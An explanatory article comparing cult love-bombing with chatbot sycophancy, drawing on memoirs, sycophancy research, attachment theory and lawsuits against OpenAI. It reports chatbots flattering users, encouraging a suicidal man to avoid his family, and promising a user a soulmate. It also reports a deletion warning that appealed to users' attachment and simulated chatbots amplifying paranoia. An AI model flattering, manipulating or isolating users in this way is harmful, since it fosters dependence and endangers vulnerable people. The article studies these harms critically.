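# Love-Bombing in Cult Recruitment and Sycophantic Flattery from Chatbots Compared

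## What love-bombing and chatbot sycophancy are

Love-bombing is intense, coordinated affection and affirmation that a group gives to a newcomer. People use the term mostly for cults, meaning high-demand religious or ideological groups, which sociologists usually call new religious movements. At a first dinner or weekend retreat, a dozen strangers may smile at a guest, listen closely and praise the guest's openness or talent. Chatbot sycophancy is the tendency of a conversational AI system to agree with, validate or praise its user whether or not this is warranted. A user who describes a business plan or a quarrel with a sister may read in reply that the plan is brilliant or that the sister was in the wrong.

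Love-bombing and chatbot sycophancy both involve flattery, meaning praise of a person's ideas, qualities or worth regardless of merit, and some people grow attached to the source of it. It is unclear whether the two produce that attachment in the same way. A recruiting group has a plan for the newcomer and may ration its affection later, while a chatbot apparently has no such plan and does not become less warm over time. If people bond with these groups because affection becomes scarce, a chatbot whose warmth is constant should produce weaker attachment, or produce it in some other way. But if warm attention is enough to create attachment, the plan behind it may make little difference to the person receiving it.

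### The origin and two meanings of "love-bombing"

Wikipedia's *Love bombing* reports that American members of the Unification Church, the movement Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea, coined the term "love bombing" in the 1970s. In a 1978 speech in London, Moon said that members smile all the time, "even at four in the morning", and that no face represents love better than a smiling one: "This is why we talk about love bomb." Moon is describing a demeanour here, and he gives no instructions for handling a guest. But he also mentions members going out "witnessing", or seeking converts, so even this friendly sense of the term was linked to recruitment early on.

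Members have used the phrase to mean sincere friendship, fellowship and concern. Mose Durst's *And Restless Are Our Hearts* does not use the term but describes the experience from a member's side. Durst taught literature at a college in Oakland, California, and joined the church's small local group in the early 1970s. He wrote that the people he met there were "precisely, not deceptive" and formed "a caring creative community". His account is firsthand, but it is also an advocate's, written partly to rebut the charge that the church brainwashed its recruits.

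Critics use the term in a different sense, which the psychology professor Margaret Singer popularised. Singer and Janja Lalich, a former cult member, gave the best-known definition in *Cults in our midst* (1995). They called love-bombing "a coordinated effort, usually under the direction of leadership", in which long-term members flood newcomers with flattery, affectionate touching and attention to their every remark. In their view, the members feign the friendship, and this "deceptive ploy" accounts for many successful recruitment drives, though only field studies can check how many. A review in The New York Review of Books likewise described love-bombing as a technique "which Moonies are taught to practice", using the popular nickname for Moon's followers.

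A guest can observe a flood of attention, and an investigator can find out whether leaders arranged it, but an outsider will find it much harder to establish that the attention is feigned. Geri-Ann Galanti, an anthropologist, ran into this difficulty when she spent a weekend under an assumed identity at a Unification Church camp in Northern California. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), she wrote that love-bombing "basically consists of giving someone a lot of positive attention", a plainer definition than Singer's, with no mention of motive. One morning a member told her that she was among the most open people the member had ever met. After Galanti made up a simple dance for the camp's talent show, at least a dozen people told her how great it was. She knew that it was not, and that the members wanted her to join. But she also saw that, if recruitment was their main motive, they believed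 they were helping to save her soul. "Is that so dishonest?" she asked, and left the question open.

Her case suggests that both meanings can apply to the same person, who may follow a recruiting routine and still mean the compliment. For a comparison with chatbots, it is therefore safer to define love-bombing by what a newcomer receives and from how many people, and to treat sincerity separately.

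The term later spread to romantic abuse, where the affection tends to come and go. *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, describes suspects who "intermittently" do things that seem loving while controlling a partner or relative.

### Agreement, praise and warmth in chatbots

Researchers first treated sycophancy in chatbots as a problem of accuracy. Under the definition that has become popular, a sycophantic model gives answers that match the user's beliefs rather than true ones (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026, *The Social Sycophancy Scale*). To test for this, researchers ask a question with a known answer, in medicine or mathematics for instance, and check whether the model accepts a wrong answer when the user insists on it.

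In 2025, Cheng and colleagues proposed the term "social sycophancy" for the excessive preservation of a user's positive self-image. They meant it to cover quarrels, moral dilemmas and personal crises, where there is no correct answer to check a chatbot's reply against. They looked for five behaviours: affirming the user's feelings, taking the user's side in a moral conflict, hedging, avoiding direct recommendations, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. The five do not include open praise, which many people have in mind when they call a chatbot sycophantic.

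People often use "sycophancy" without distinguishing between agreeing with the user, praising the user and being warm, but a chatbot can do one without the others. It agrees when it tells a user that she was right to stop speaking to her brother. It praises her when it calls her unusually perceptive. It is warm when it sounds glad to hear from her, which it can do while telling her that she treated her brother badly.

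The distinction matters for the comparison because love-bombing, as outsiders describe it, involves a lot of praise and warmth but little agreement, since a religious group has a doctrine to teach. Galanti sat through three lectures a day. When members of her discussion group each named the best part of the day, she didn't mention the volleyball, which she had enjoyed most, and chose an answer that suited the group's values. She adapted her answer to the people flattering her, whereas a sycophantic chatbot adapts its answers to the user.

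Rehani and colleagues built their scale to measure sycophancy where no right answer exists. They began with 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour, drawn from research and dictionary definitions, and asked 291 people recruited online to apply them to conversations about stressful topics. A second sample of 291 people and a third of 295 then read conversations in which the researchers had instructed the chatbot either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Each participant read one conversation and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on each statement. The researchers kept eight statements, which they grouped into three facets using factor analysis, a method for finding which ratings rise and fall together. The three-facet version fitted the third sample's ratings better than a single scale did.

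The facets correlated quite differently with people's opinions of the chatbot. The table gives the correlations, which range from −1 to 1, for the second sample and then the third. "Social attraction" covers, for example, whether the chatbot could be a friend.

| Facet | What people rated | Trust | Social attraction | Perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's view; not disagreeing; not questioning assumptions | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.34, 0.34 |
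| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery; eagerness to please; trying to get into the user's good graces | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.20, −0.27 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation; excitement at engaging with the user | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.31 | 0.45, 0.45 |

People trusted a chatbot less when it seemed more obsequious and more when it seemed more excited, while agreement made no difference. Excitement is only part of warmth, but it is the closest thing to warmth that the scale measures, and it was fairly independent of the rest of the scale. In the second sample, the flattering chatbot scored 4.46 on uncritical agreement and 3.82 on obsequiousness, while the challenging one scored 2.70 and 2.17. Their excitement scores were closer, at 3.93 and 3.51, so the chatbot instructed to push back still seemed keen to talk.

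These are correlations, so they do not establish that flattery lowers trust. The participants were also reading praise meant for somebody else, and Rehani and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder for its recipient to notice, because agreement may simply look like good sense. Flattery may work even on people who notice it. During her weekend, Galanti recognised the compliment about her openness as love-bombing when she heard it, and it still made her feel good. An onlooker's dislike of flattery is therefore poor evidence that it fails with the person being flattered.

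The scale also doesn't measure motive. Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who flatters for gain, often insincerely. Rehani and colleagues tried statements about sincerity but dropped them because the answers weren't consistently related to the other ratings. A high score on the finished scale reflects how a chatbot comes across, whether or not anyone profits from the flattery.

The team also had three language models use the scale to rate all 838 conversations in the pool that supplied material for the second and third samples. Each model distinguished the flattering chatbot from the challenging one on every facet. But the models' excitement ratings for the two chatbots differed by about two points, while the human raters' differed by roughly 0.4. Automated ratings may therefore exaggerate how closely people associate warmth with flattery.

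### What counts as attachment

Attachment is a bond whose signs are seeking the other out, relying on them and feeling distressed when separated. To measure these signs, researchers can count return visits, messages or hours spent. They can ask whether someone turns to the group or the chatbot for comfort and help with decisions, and whether they still turn to anyone else. They can also record separation distress, which is sadness or anxiety after contact ends.

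Any one of these signs can mislead. A programmer may open a chatbot fifty times a day without caring about it, and a guest at a remote camp may stay because there is no ride home until Sunday. Separation distress is harder to explain away, but it appears only once contact stops, so studies of people who are still in a group or still using a chatbot mostly can't measure it. Liking and trust are weaker than attachment. The social attraction ratings that Rehani and colleagues collected measure liking rather than attachment, since the participants had never spoken to the chatbot.

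Galanti wrote that after two and a half days she had "developed a few attachments", above all to two of the women, but there is little evidence of attachment in the stricter sense. She reported affection for them and guilt at deceiving them, and asked the friend who collected her to remind her what was so bad about the Moonies. However, she went home on schedule and described no distress at leaving. Durst showed more signs of attachment. He went back to the group's apartment "over and over again", opened his home to the church, gave up his bedroom and let a younger member run the household. He never left, so his account doesn't include a separation. He also attributed his attachment to the members' ideals and the teaching as well as their kindness, so we shouldn't assume that affection explains every bond that forms where it is present.

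### How the two compare

Love-bombing and chatbot sycophancy differ most clearly in who does the flattering and when. Love-bombing comes from several people together at the start of a relationship, while a chatbot usually talks with its user one-on-one and can flatter new and long-time users alike.

In critics' accounts, what the group wants in return becomes clear later. *Cultic Conversion* (Stellway, 1979), an early critical use of the term, describes a five-stage model of how cults win converts. In the first stage, smiling devotees "shower their guests with compliments" and offer seemingly unconditional acceptance. By the later stages, the group is cultivating guilt, pressing for pledges and property, and punishing those who break its rules. Richard Stellway, a sociologist addressing fellow Christians, based the model on the practices of five groups, including the Unification Church and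 the People's Temple, and acknowledged that it did not wholly describe any one of them. The model also does not measure how often warmth gives way to punishment.

Contingent affection, which depends on what the recipient does, may begin sooner than that. At Galanti's camp the support was lavish, but "There was no way to fail – except not to take part." Withdrawal is the reduction or removal of affection given earlier. In ICSA Today, a magazine about cults, a former follower of a guru described receiving attention, approval and presents at first, and later being taught that selfless servants should not expect praise. Singer's definition of love-bombing covers only the early flood of affection, which withdrawal may or may not follow.

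The table leaves open whether chatbot flattery is unstrategic and whether it is never withdrawn, although chatbots are commonly described in both ways. A chatbot has no group to recruit for, but the company that runs it may gain from continued use, and finding out why chatbots flatter would require records from deployed systems. The flattery can also stop suddenly, even if users have done nothing to lose it. Rehani and colleagues mention that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, recalled an update because it was too sycophantic.

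| | Love-bombing | Chatbot sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Early, often in the first hours or days | At any point, for new and old users alike |
| Number of flatterers | Many, acting together | Usually one system |
| Purpose | Recruitment, according to critics; sincere friendship, according to members | Apparently unstrategic (to be tested) |
| Asked in return | At first, joining in; later, in critics' accounts, loyalty, obedience and property | Nothing explicit beyond further use |
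| Contingent? | On taking part and, in critics' accounts, on complying | Apparently not (to be tested) |
| Withdrawn? | Sometimes, in critics' and former members' accounts | Apparently never as a response to the user, though a company can change the system (to be tested) |

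## What former cult members and chatbot users report

People who became attached to a recruiting group or a chatbot have described the experience in memoirs, interviews, lawsuits and online forums. Their accounts begin in much the same way, with people who were often lonely receiving a great deal of attention and feeling accepted. Former group members go on to describe work, rules and criticism, while most chatbot users describe more of the same attention.

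### Memories of recruitment

In his memoir *Crazy for God* (1979), Christopher Edwards describes being love-bombed as a recruit and then love-bombing others as a recruiter. In the summer of 1975, he had just graduated from Yale and his girlfriend had left him. A young man in Berkeley, California, invited him to dinner with friends who called themselves the Family. According to The New York Review of Books, the hosts' constant smiling puzzled Edwards a little, but their interest in him was a relief after years of mockery and argument at college. They piled brownies on his plate, and that night they drove him to their farm at Boonville, ninety miles north of San Francisco.

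At Boonville, members kept Edwards company at all times, even in the bathroom, and filled the days with singing, shouting and group games. He wrote that he had found "the warmth and free acceptance for which I had been searching". He signed up for another week and then three more. Nobody told him the farm belonged to the Unification Church. According to the Kirkus review of his book, the group that recruited him was a front called Creative Community Projects.

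By his fourth week Edwards was helping to indoctrinate newcomers, and within six weeks of the dinner he was a full-time member who recruited or sold flowers for 17 hours at a stretch. He also learned to love-bomb, which he described as flattering the prospective recruit, smiling lovingly without a break and aiming his gaze two inches behind the person's eyes. His account supports the critics' claim that members practised a method, though he was by then a believer himself.

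Edwards agreed to stay for about a month before anyone sent him out to sell flowers, so by his account the warmth came before the heavy demands. But the warmth was already mildly conditional, because members gave extra compliments, hugs and sweets to recruits who joined in. It also came with constant company and exhausting activity, and no one can tell from a memoir how much effect each of the three had.

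Thomas Case (1988) faced a demand much sooner. In *A Summer With the Moonies*, he recalled joining the same church's "Oakland Family" without knowing whose organisation it was. He attributed his decision mostly to a lively woman he calls Sybil and his attraction to her. The morning after the training session, he told her he would hang around for a while and get a feel for the place. "It doesn't work that way," she answered, smiling. Case was taken aback, then decided he liked the idea and asked her for a job.

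The sharpest reported turn from affection to criticism happened in a much smaller group. Star Spider spent about seven years with a married couple who had befriended her while she was working at a juice bar. In an interview summarised by Missildine in *The Black River*, she said that the couple "made me feel extremely special" and were impressed by everything she told them. It felt like falling in love. Then one night they showed her a slide presentation that listed all her flaws. Penance rituals, restricted food and isolation from her family followed. She came to hate herself but was still "absolutely hooked".

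Her case fits the idea that people cling harder to affection once it becomes scarce, but she explains it a little differently. She says she stayed because she believed she could become a better person and that only the couple knew how. Wanting to win back their approval may have been part of that, but she doesn't put it that way.

Other people remember the affection as real. Mose Durst, who stayed in the Unification Church, insisted that its members were sincere, and Barbara Underwood wrote about it fondly even after leaving. She belonged for four years, raised money for it and managed a team of flower sellers. She left after a deprogramming, in which people hired by a member's family try to argue the member out of the group, then married one of her deprogrammers and became a deprogrammer herself. Yet in *Hostage to Heaven*, she remembered "a romantic and intense world that needed each and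 every one of us", and said that she had found no other community of worship as energising. Her reviewer thought the book was frequently dishonest, but her fond memories are harder to dismiss because they run against her later work. She was mainly describing life among members, though, so her account is weaker evidence of how sincerely they treated a guest at a first dinner.

Edwards's later experiences influenced his memories in the opposite direction. After seven months, his parents had a well-known deprogrammer, Ted Patrick, seize him and take him to a Holiday Inn. He then spent a year in psychotherapy, and by 1979 he was lecturing and counselling people about cults. By the time he published his description of the dinner, he had learned to see it as the first step in a deception. That hindsight may have corrected his understanding of what the hosts were doing, but it may also have changed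 his memory of how the evening felt.

### Montell's comparison and the lawsuits

In November 2025, Amanda Montell, a linguist who studies the language of cults, told the news site TechCrunch that there was "definitely some love-bombing going on" with ChatGPT, as Landymore reported in *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family*. She said that cult leaders want to seem "the one and only answer" to a person's problems, and that ChatGPT comes across the same way.

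Montell uses "love-bombing" broadly. In *Cultish*, a Psychiatric Times interview about her book of the same name, she called a toxic relationship "a cult of 1" and listed love-bombing among the tactics that prolong it. In this sense, love-bombing requires only one flatterer, so her comparison concerns only what the user hears. Gizmodo reported that Lopez, a writer who studied what she termed "parasitic AI", rejected the cult label because the systems do not act in a coordinated way.

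TechCrunch had interviewed Montell about seven lawsuits that users and bereaved families in the United States and Canada filed against OpenAI that month. One concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23 when he died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT told him it loved him and would always be there, and encouraged him to avoid the people around him. When he felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, it allegedly told him he didn't owe anyone his "presence". His worried parents asked for a wellness check, which ChatGPT allegedly called "violating". If the allegations are accurate, the chatbot was affectionate and sided with him against his family in the same conversations.

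Some of the plaintiffs describe their own experience. Allan Brooks, 48, alleges that he suffered serious emotional and psychological harm, according to Futurism's *Suicide Machine*. Matt and Maria Raine had already sued in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. They blamed the human-like manner and sycophancy of GPT-4o, the model he used, and said his death resulted from "deliberate design choices", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied responsibility, according to PolitiFact.

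The cases are still in progress. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Shamblin and Brooks suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' motion included wrongful death claims.

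The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make OpenAI subject to strict liability, or a service, as the company argues. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, reports that families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

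Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. This allegation, if proven, would undermine the view that chatbots flatter without a purpose. But a court could decide the states' main claim, that OpenAI misled the public about safety, without settling why the models flatter.

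Lawsuits are also an awkward source for studying attachment. Lawyers quote the exchanges that help their clients, and these may be a small part of months of conversation. When the user has died, relatives and lawyers have to infer from the transcripts what the words meant to him. Flattery is not the main complaint in every suit. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced his son to dark ideas, which is a different kind of influence from praise.

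### Users who became attached

*ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes the experience of Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter in California who shared her transcripts with a reporter. In the spring of 2025, she was using ChatGPT to work on scripts when, as she recalls, it wrote, "You have created a way for me to communicate with you", and added that it had been with her through several lifetimes. Small believes in past lives, but she says she never asked for this story and at first thought it was crazy. Soon she was spending more than ten hours a day with the chatbot, which had named itself Solara. It promised her a soulmate, and later a creative partner who would help her break into Hollywood.

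On 27 April Small went to a beach to meet the soulmate, and nobody came. When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT dropped the Solara voice and apologised in its generic one. She sobbed in her car. ChatGPT then went back to the Solara voice and told her she had been brave. She kept talking to it until a second promised meeting, at a Los Angeles bookshop on 24 May, also failed.

Of these chatbot stories, Small's comes closest to showing warmth that stops and starts again. But the chatbot's voice changed after she asked a question, and she had not disobeyed or tried to leave. Her distress is also hard to interpret, because she had just lost the prospect of a wife and a career as well as Solara's company. Looking back, she says the experience gave her companionship and a sense of purpose. She also says the chatbot reflected and expanded on what she wanted to hear: "So I was engaging with myself."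 She still uses chatbots and switches them to what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels drawn in.

Others have been told they are special, as Small was. The journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré said on the podcast Depresh Mode (2025) that many people with delusions about chatbots believe that one "special user" has awakened the system. Users' stories are a better guide than chat logs to why such messages appeal, though the logs can show how common they are.

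*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. Three coders sorted the entries by type where they could. They found 125 from people absorbed in role-play and fictional worlds, 86 from people who had become emotionally attached to a chatbot as if it were a real person, and 13 from people who couldn't stop asking a chatbot for information.

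Flattery mattered most to the second type. One user with low self-esteem got hooked on a "false sense of validation and love" and enjoyed the endless compliments. Another, in love with a chatbot girlfriend, felt that for once the attention was on him. (The researchers paraphrased all quotations to protect the users.) But when they discussed this type, Shen and colleagues counted 13 entries that mentioned the chatbot's agreeableness, 23 that mentioned loneliness and 33 that described an intimate relationship. Validation seems to be one of several attractions, and few of these users singled it out.

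The study also found some evidence of separation distress. Among the 197 entries that reported symptoms, 38 described bad feelings when the person couldn't use the chatbot, and 45 described failed attempts to cut down. The distress appeared in 22% of these entries from emotionally attached users and 17% of those from role-players, but the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much. People can evidently miss an absorbing story as well as a companion who praises them, so distress at stopping does not prove that a user has bonded with a flattering chatbot.

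Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so they found people who thought they had a problem. Their study can describe what such people go through, but it can't estimate how many chatbot users become attached or whether flattery makes attachment more likely.

### Users who dislike the flattery

Many other chatbot users find the flattery annoying. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 users from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, covering July to December 2025. They read a portion closely and used word lists to estimate how often each theme appeared in the whole set. Many users complained that answers opened with praise for an ordinary question. One wanted to scream, "Just answer the damn question directly." Another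 had learned to skip the compliments.

The researchers estimated that 9.46% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 9.96% expressed positive ones. About 8% dealt with custom instructions for reducing it, and 1.4% dealt with addiction. Users who liked the validation often had a particular need for it. Some were recovering from trauma or had few people to talk to, and some credited the validation with saving their lives.

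The near tie between positive and negative reactions is only a rough measure of users' opinions. Noshin and colleagues acknowledge that word lists miss some of the ways people express themselves. Their 73 search terms included "letter", "press" and "conversation", which would also pick up posts unrelated to flattery. A word list may also count a sarcastic quotation of ChatGPT's praise as approval. The figures do show that both reactions are common on the forum, so flattery doesn't charm everyone who receives it.

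Flattery can also stop working while it continues. One user had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it. After coming to see the praise as a deliberate design choice, the user stopped believing it, lost all motivation and gave up, even though the chatbot was as warm as before.

Nobody has counted the people who received the praise and were unaffected. A user who ignores a chatbot's compliments has little reason to write about them, and a guest who enjoyed a group's hospitality and then went home had little reason to write a memoir. Geri-Ann Galanti did write about her visit to the Unification Church's camp, but she had gone there to study it. Without such a count, we cannot determine from personal accounts how often love-bombing or chatbot flattery leads to attachment.

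### Where the accounts agree and differ

Edwards, Star Spider, Small and the users in Shen and colleagues' study all describe being singled out and feeling at home with whoever was paying attention to them. Several had been lonely beforehand. A chatbot user who had moved away and gone years without kind human contact felt "loved and cared for", which is close to what Edwards felt at Boonville. Edwards wrote more than forty years before ChatGPT existed, so these similarities are unlikely to come from a shared script. They may partly reflect how people tell stories of disillusionment, in which a happy beginning makes the later betrayal stand out.

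After leaving her group, Star Spider studied manipulation and listed features she believes AI shares with it. The list begins with love-bombing and includes "frictionless companionship", a single source of truth and growing isolation. It omits the catalogue of flaws, which did much to keep her feeling that she was never good enough. Her list therefore matches the early months of her own story better than the years that followed.

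The most obvious difference is that a recruit gains a group. Edwards concluded that "Group affiliation is a stronger force than ideology", and a member who leaves may lose every friend made inside. A chatbot user's friends are outside the chat, and they can make quitting easier. In Shen and colleagues' study, all four of the emotionally attached users who rated "making real connections" as a way to quit found it helpful. Small met others like herself only after her time with Solara had ended, in an online support forum she now helps moderate. Most of the users in these accounts were alone with the chatbot, though Lopez described some who promote their chatbot's persona to other people.

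Former members also describe obligations that chatbot users don't. Sybil told Case on his first morning that he couldn't just relax. One user in Shen and colleagues' study, by contrast, valued the chatbot because it was impossible to hurt or disappoint. Shen and colleagues argue that much of the appeal is getting exactly what one wants with very little effort. Users can still give up a lot, as Small's ten-hour days suggest, but the chatbot's affectionate messages did not depend on that sacrifice.

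Leaving a chatbot can also be difficult. Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". One user found this manipulative. The warning came from the company rather than a character, and it appealed to users' attachment as they tried to leave.

Star Spider endured years of coldness and Small experienced it once, briefly. The attached users in Shen and colleagues' study mostly describe constant warmth, yet some of them struggled to stop using chatbots. Edwards and Star Spider were already attached before the harshest treatment began. If their memories are right, steady warmth can be enough to start an attachment to a group or a chatbot, and later coldness is more likely to explain why some members stay than why they joined.

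## What theories of attachment predict if praise is never withdrawn

Psychological theories of attachment predict different effects from constant praise. According to some, a strong bond requires a period of fear, harm or uncertainty, while according to others, warmth or the feeling of being understood is enough. Most of these theories come from research on laboratory animals, abusive relationships, couples or drug addiction, so applying them to a recruitment dinner or a chatbot requires inferences that the original researchers often did not draw.

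### Intermittent reinforcement

Intermittent reinforcement is reward that follows a behaviour only some of the time. Once the reward stops, a behaviour learned this way usually lasts longer than one rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where "extinction" means the fading of a behaviour after its reward ends. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on behavioural therapy for autism, describes a trade-off in which constant reward establishes a behaviour quickly, but the behaviour also fades quickly once the reward stops.

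One explanation, which *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* sets out, is that the end of a reward is harder to notice when the reward was intermittent. Suppose a newcomer phones a member of a group and hears praise on every call. A single call without praise signals a change, because it has never happened before. If the praise instead comes on half the calls, at random, one call without it means very little. The chance of four such calls in a row is about 6%, just above the 5% cut-off that researchers often use, and the chance of five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. It therefore takes about five calls without praise before bad luck looks unlikely. If praise came on only one call in ten, the newcomer would need 29 to reach the same cut-off.

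The example exaggerates how fragile constant reward is, since real people allow for a bad mood or a poor connection. Someone praised on nine calls in ten would need two calls without praise, rather than one, to notice a change. But the general pattern matches the animal research. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, reports that animals rewarded on only one training trial in ten take ten times as many unrewarded trials to stop responding as animals rewarded on every trial.

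These results concern what happens after the reward ends. As long as a chatbot keeps praising its user, extinction would not begin, and the habit of opening the app should continue. Constant praise should also establish that habit in fewer contacts. According to Gallistel, animals need the same number of rewards to learn a response whether the rewards are constant or intermittent. If a habit took ten rewards to form, it would form in ten contacts with constant praise and in about twenty with praise half the time.

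A sudden end to constant praise could still hurt. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) summarises a leading explanation, frustration theory. An animal that doesn't get an expected reward becomes agitated, and intermittent reward teaches it to keep going in that state. A person used to constant praise has had no such practice. The theory therefore suggests that they would be sharply distressed when the praise ended but would stop seeking it fairly quickly.

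Reward also strengthens the behavior that earns it, so the extra compliments recruits at Boonville got for joining in should have made them more likely to join in again. A chatbot that praises its users whatever they do should strengthen only their habit of talking to it.

It is uncertain how well this applies to people. Researchers have tested the effect mainly in animals, as *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* points out. Slot machines are the usual human example, but *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites a report that the evidence even on gambling is sparse. The effect can also disappear. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) trained mice with signals that led to food either every time or half the time, but both signals brought the same amount of food per minute. When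 the food stopped, the mice stopped responding to both signals at a similar pace, although an earlier experiment of this kind had found a difference. How much praise someone gets in a day may therefore matter more than the share of messages that contain it.

Lowe and colleagues describe an experiment by Frode Svartdal in which people pressed buttons and a computer told them when they were correct. When each person received either constant or occasional feedback, the behaviour that had earned occasional feedback lasted longer, which is the usual effect. When the same people received both, the effect reversed, and the behaviour that had earned constant feedback lasted longer. Many chatbot users are in a similar position, since they get constant praise from a chatbot and occasional praise from people they know. Their chatbot habit could therefore last longer than the standard theory suggests.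 But being told "correct" in a button-pressing task is very different from receiving affection, and rats in a similar experiment showed the usual effect.

Intermittent reinforcement does little to distinguish love-bombing from chatbot flattery at first, because a guest's first weekend with a cult also brings nearly constant praise. It becomes more relevant once the cult's compliments are rare.

### Traumatic bonding

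The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed that strong attachments form when one person has much more power than another and alternates between harming them and treating them kindly. The harm leaves the weaker person in need of comfort, which the stronger person then provides. A classic laboratory experiment on gains and losses of approval is based on a milder version of this idea, that kindness has more effect after harshness.

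To test their theory, Dutton and Painter (1993) interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence. The women also completed questionnaires about their attachment to the former partner, their self-esteem and their trauma symptoms, and did so again six months later. Their paper, *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, reports that attachment had fallen by only about 27% over that time. The total amount of abuse, how intermittent it was, and the difference in power between the partners together accounted for 55% of the variance among the women in attachment at six months. Intermittency and shifts in the balance of power were especially strong predictors.

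This is good support for the theory within abusive relationships, but it does not show that affection needs abuse to bind people. Every woman in the study had left an abusive partner, so the study cannot show whether women who had left consistently kind partners would have felt less attached. The 55% is for the three features combined and does not measure the effect of intermittency alone. The women also described their relationships after leaving, when any remaining attachment may have influenced how they remembered the good periods.

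More recent interviews suggest that the attachment begins before the harm. The University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build 'trauma bonds' with victims* (2025) describes criminologist Mags Lesiak's interviews with 18 women whose abusive relationships had safely ended. Many recalled love-bombing at first, then cruelty mixed unpredictably with warmth. The women were economically independent, and many had lived apart from the partner, so money and housing do not explain the bond. Yet most felt drawn to go back, and three had moved to new cities to make contact less likely.

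Lesiak compares the pattern of affection and cruelty to a slot machine. But the women she interviewed also remembered great happiness early on, and she says the later cruelty left them desperate to preserve their first image of the man. The cruelty seems to have strengthened a bond that affection had already started. Since all the women went through both phases, her study can't show how long affection alone would have held them.

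A strict reading of traumatic bonding theory predicts only a weak attachment to someone who praises constantly and never does harm. The theory therefore explains recruitment poorly, because the hosts of a first dinner have not harmed their guest. It better fits the later experience of Star Spider, whose admirers went on to present her with a list of her flaws. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* lists cults among the settings where people bond with those who hurt them, and warns that no theory of how this happens is widely accepted. A comparison with chatbots needs to measure the longing that remains after such a relationship ends, but *Traumatic Bonding*, an encyclopedia entry, reports little rigorous research on it.

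### Fear and refuge in the same group

Alexandra Stein, who left a secretive political group in Minneapolis in 1991 and later trained as a researcher, applied a related idea to cults. She began with the attachment theory of the British psychologist John Bowlby, who held that frightened people run toward someone, usually a person they are already attached to, as well as away from the threat.

In *How totalism works*, Stein argues that a controlling group turns this response against its members. The group frightens them, for example with criticism, exhaustion or talk of an approaching apocalypse, while presenting itself as the only safe place. A frightened member therefore seeks comfort from the source of the fear, never fully calms down, and keeps trying. Attachment researchers call this state "fright without solution". Stein believes it also stops people from thinking clearly about the relationship,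 which lets the leader supply an explanation for their distress.

Stein's main research subject was the Newman Tendency, a political and therapeutic group in New York. The group gave each member a "friend" who monitored and criticised them. One former member, Denise, had to phone in for therapy from public telephones while travelling for the group's campaigns, and paid for the sessions herself. She told Stein that she had been very afraid.

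The theory implies that a group must cut its members off from other sources of comfort, since anyone who can find comfort elsewhere can escape the loop. Stein's own departure fits this, because she left with two other disillusioned members after the three had begun to confirm one another's doubts. But she interviewed people who had already left a group she regarded as totalitarian, so her study can't show how many members of warmer groups form the same kind of bond.

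If a group or chatbot never causes fear, Stein's account predicts no fear-driven bond. But by Bowlby's simpler account, a person under stress may still come to rely on any dependable source of comfort, and a chatbot is available at three in the morning. That would be an ordinary attachment to a safe haven, and losing it during a bad period could still be painful.

A chatbot might also cause fear without withdrawing any praise. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports 300 simulated conversations between two copies of a language model, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other playing the chatbot. Each one's paranoia increased the other's. A real chatbot that agreed with someone's suspicions could thus make them more afraid while they kept turning to it for reassurance. No humans took part, so this is only a possible route to the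 loop that Stein describes. It would depend on agreement, the part of sycophancy that love-bombing mostly lacks.

### Perceived responsiveness

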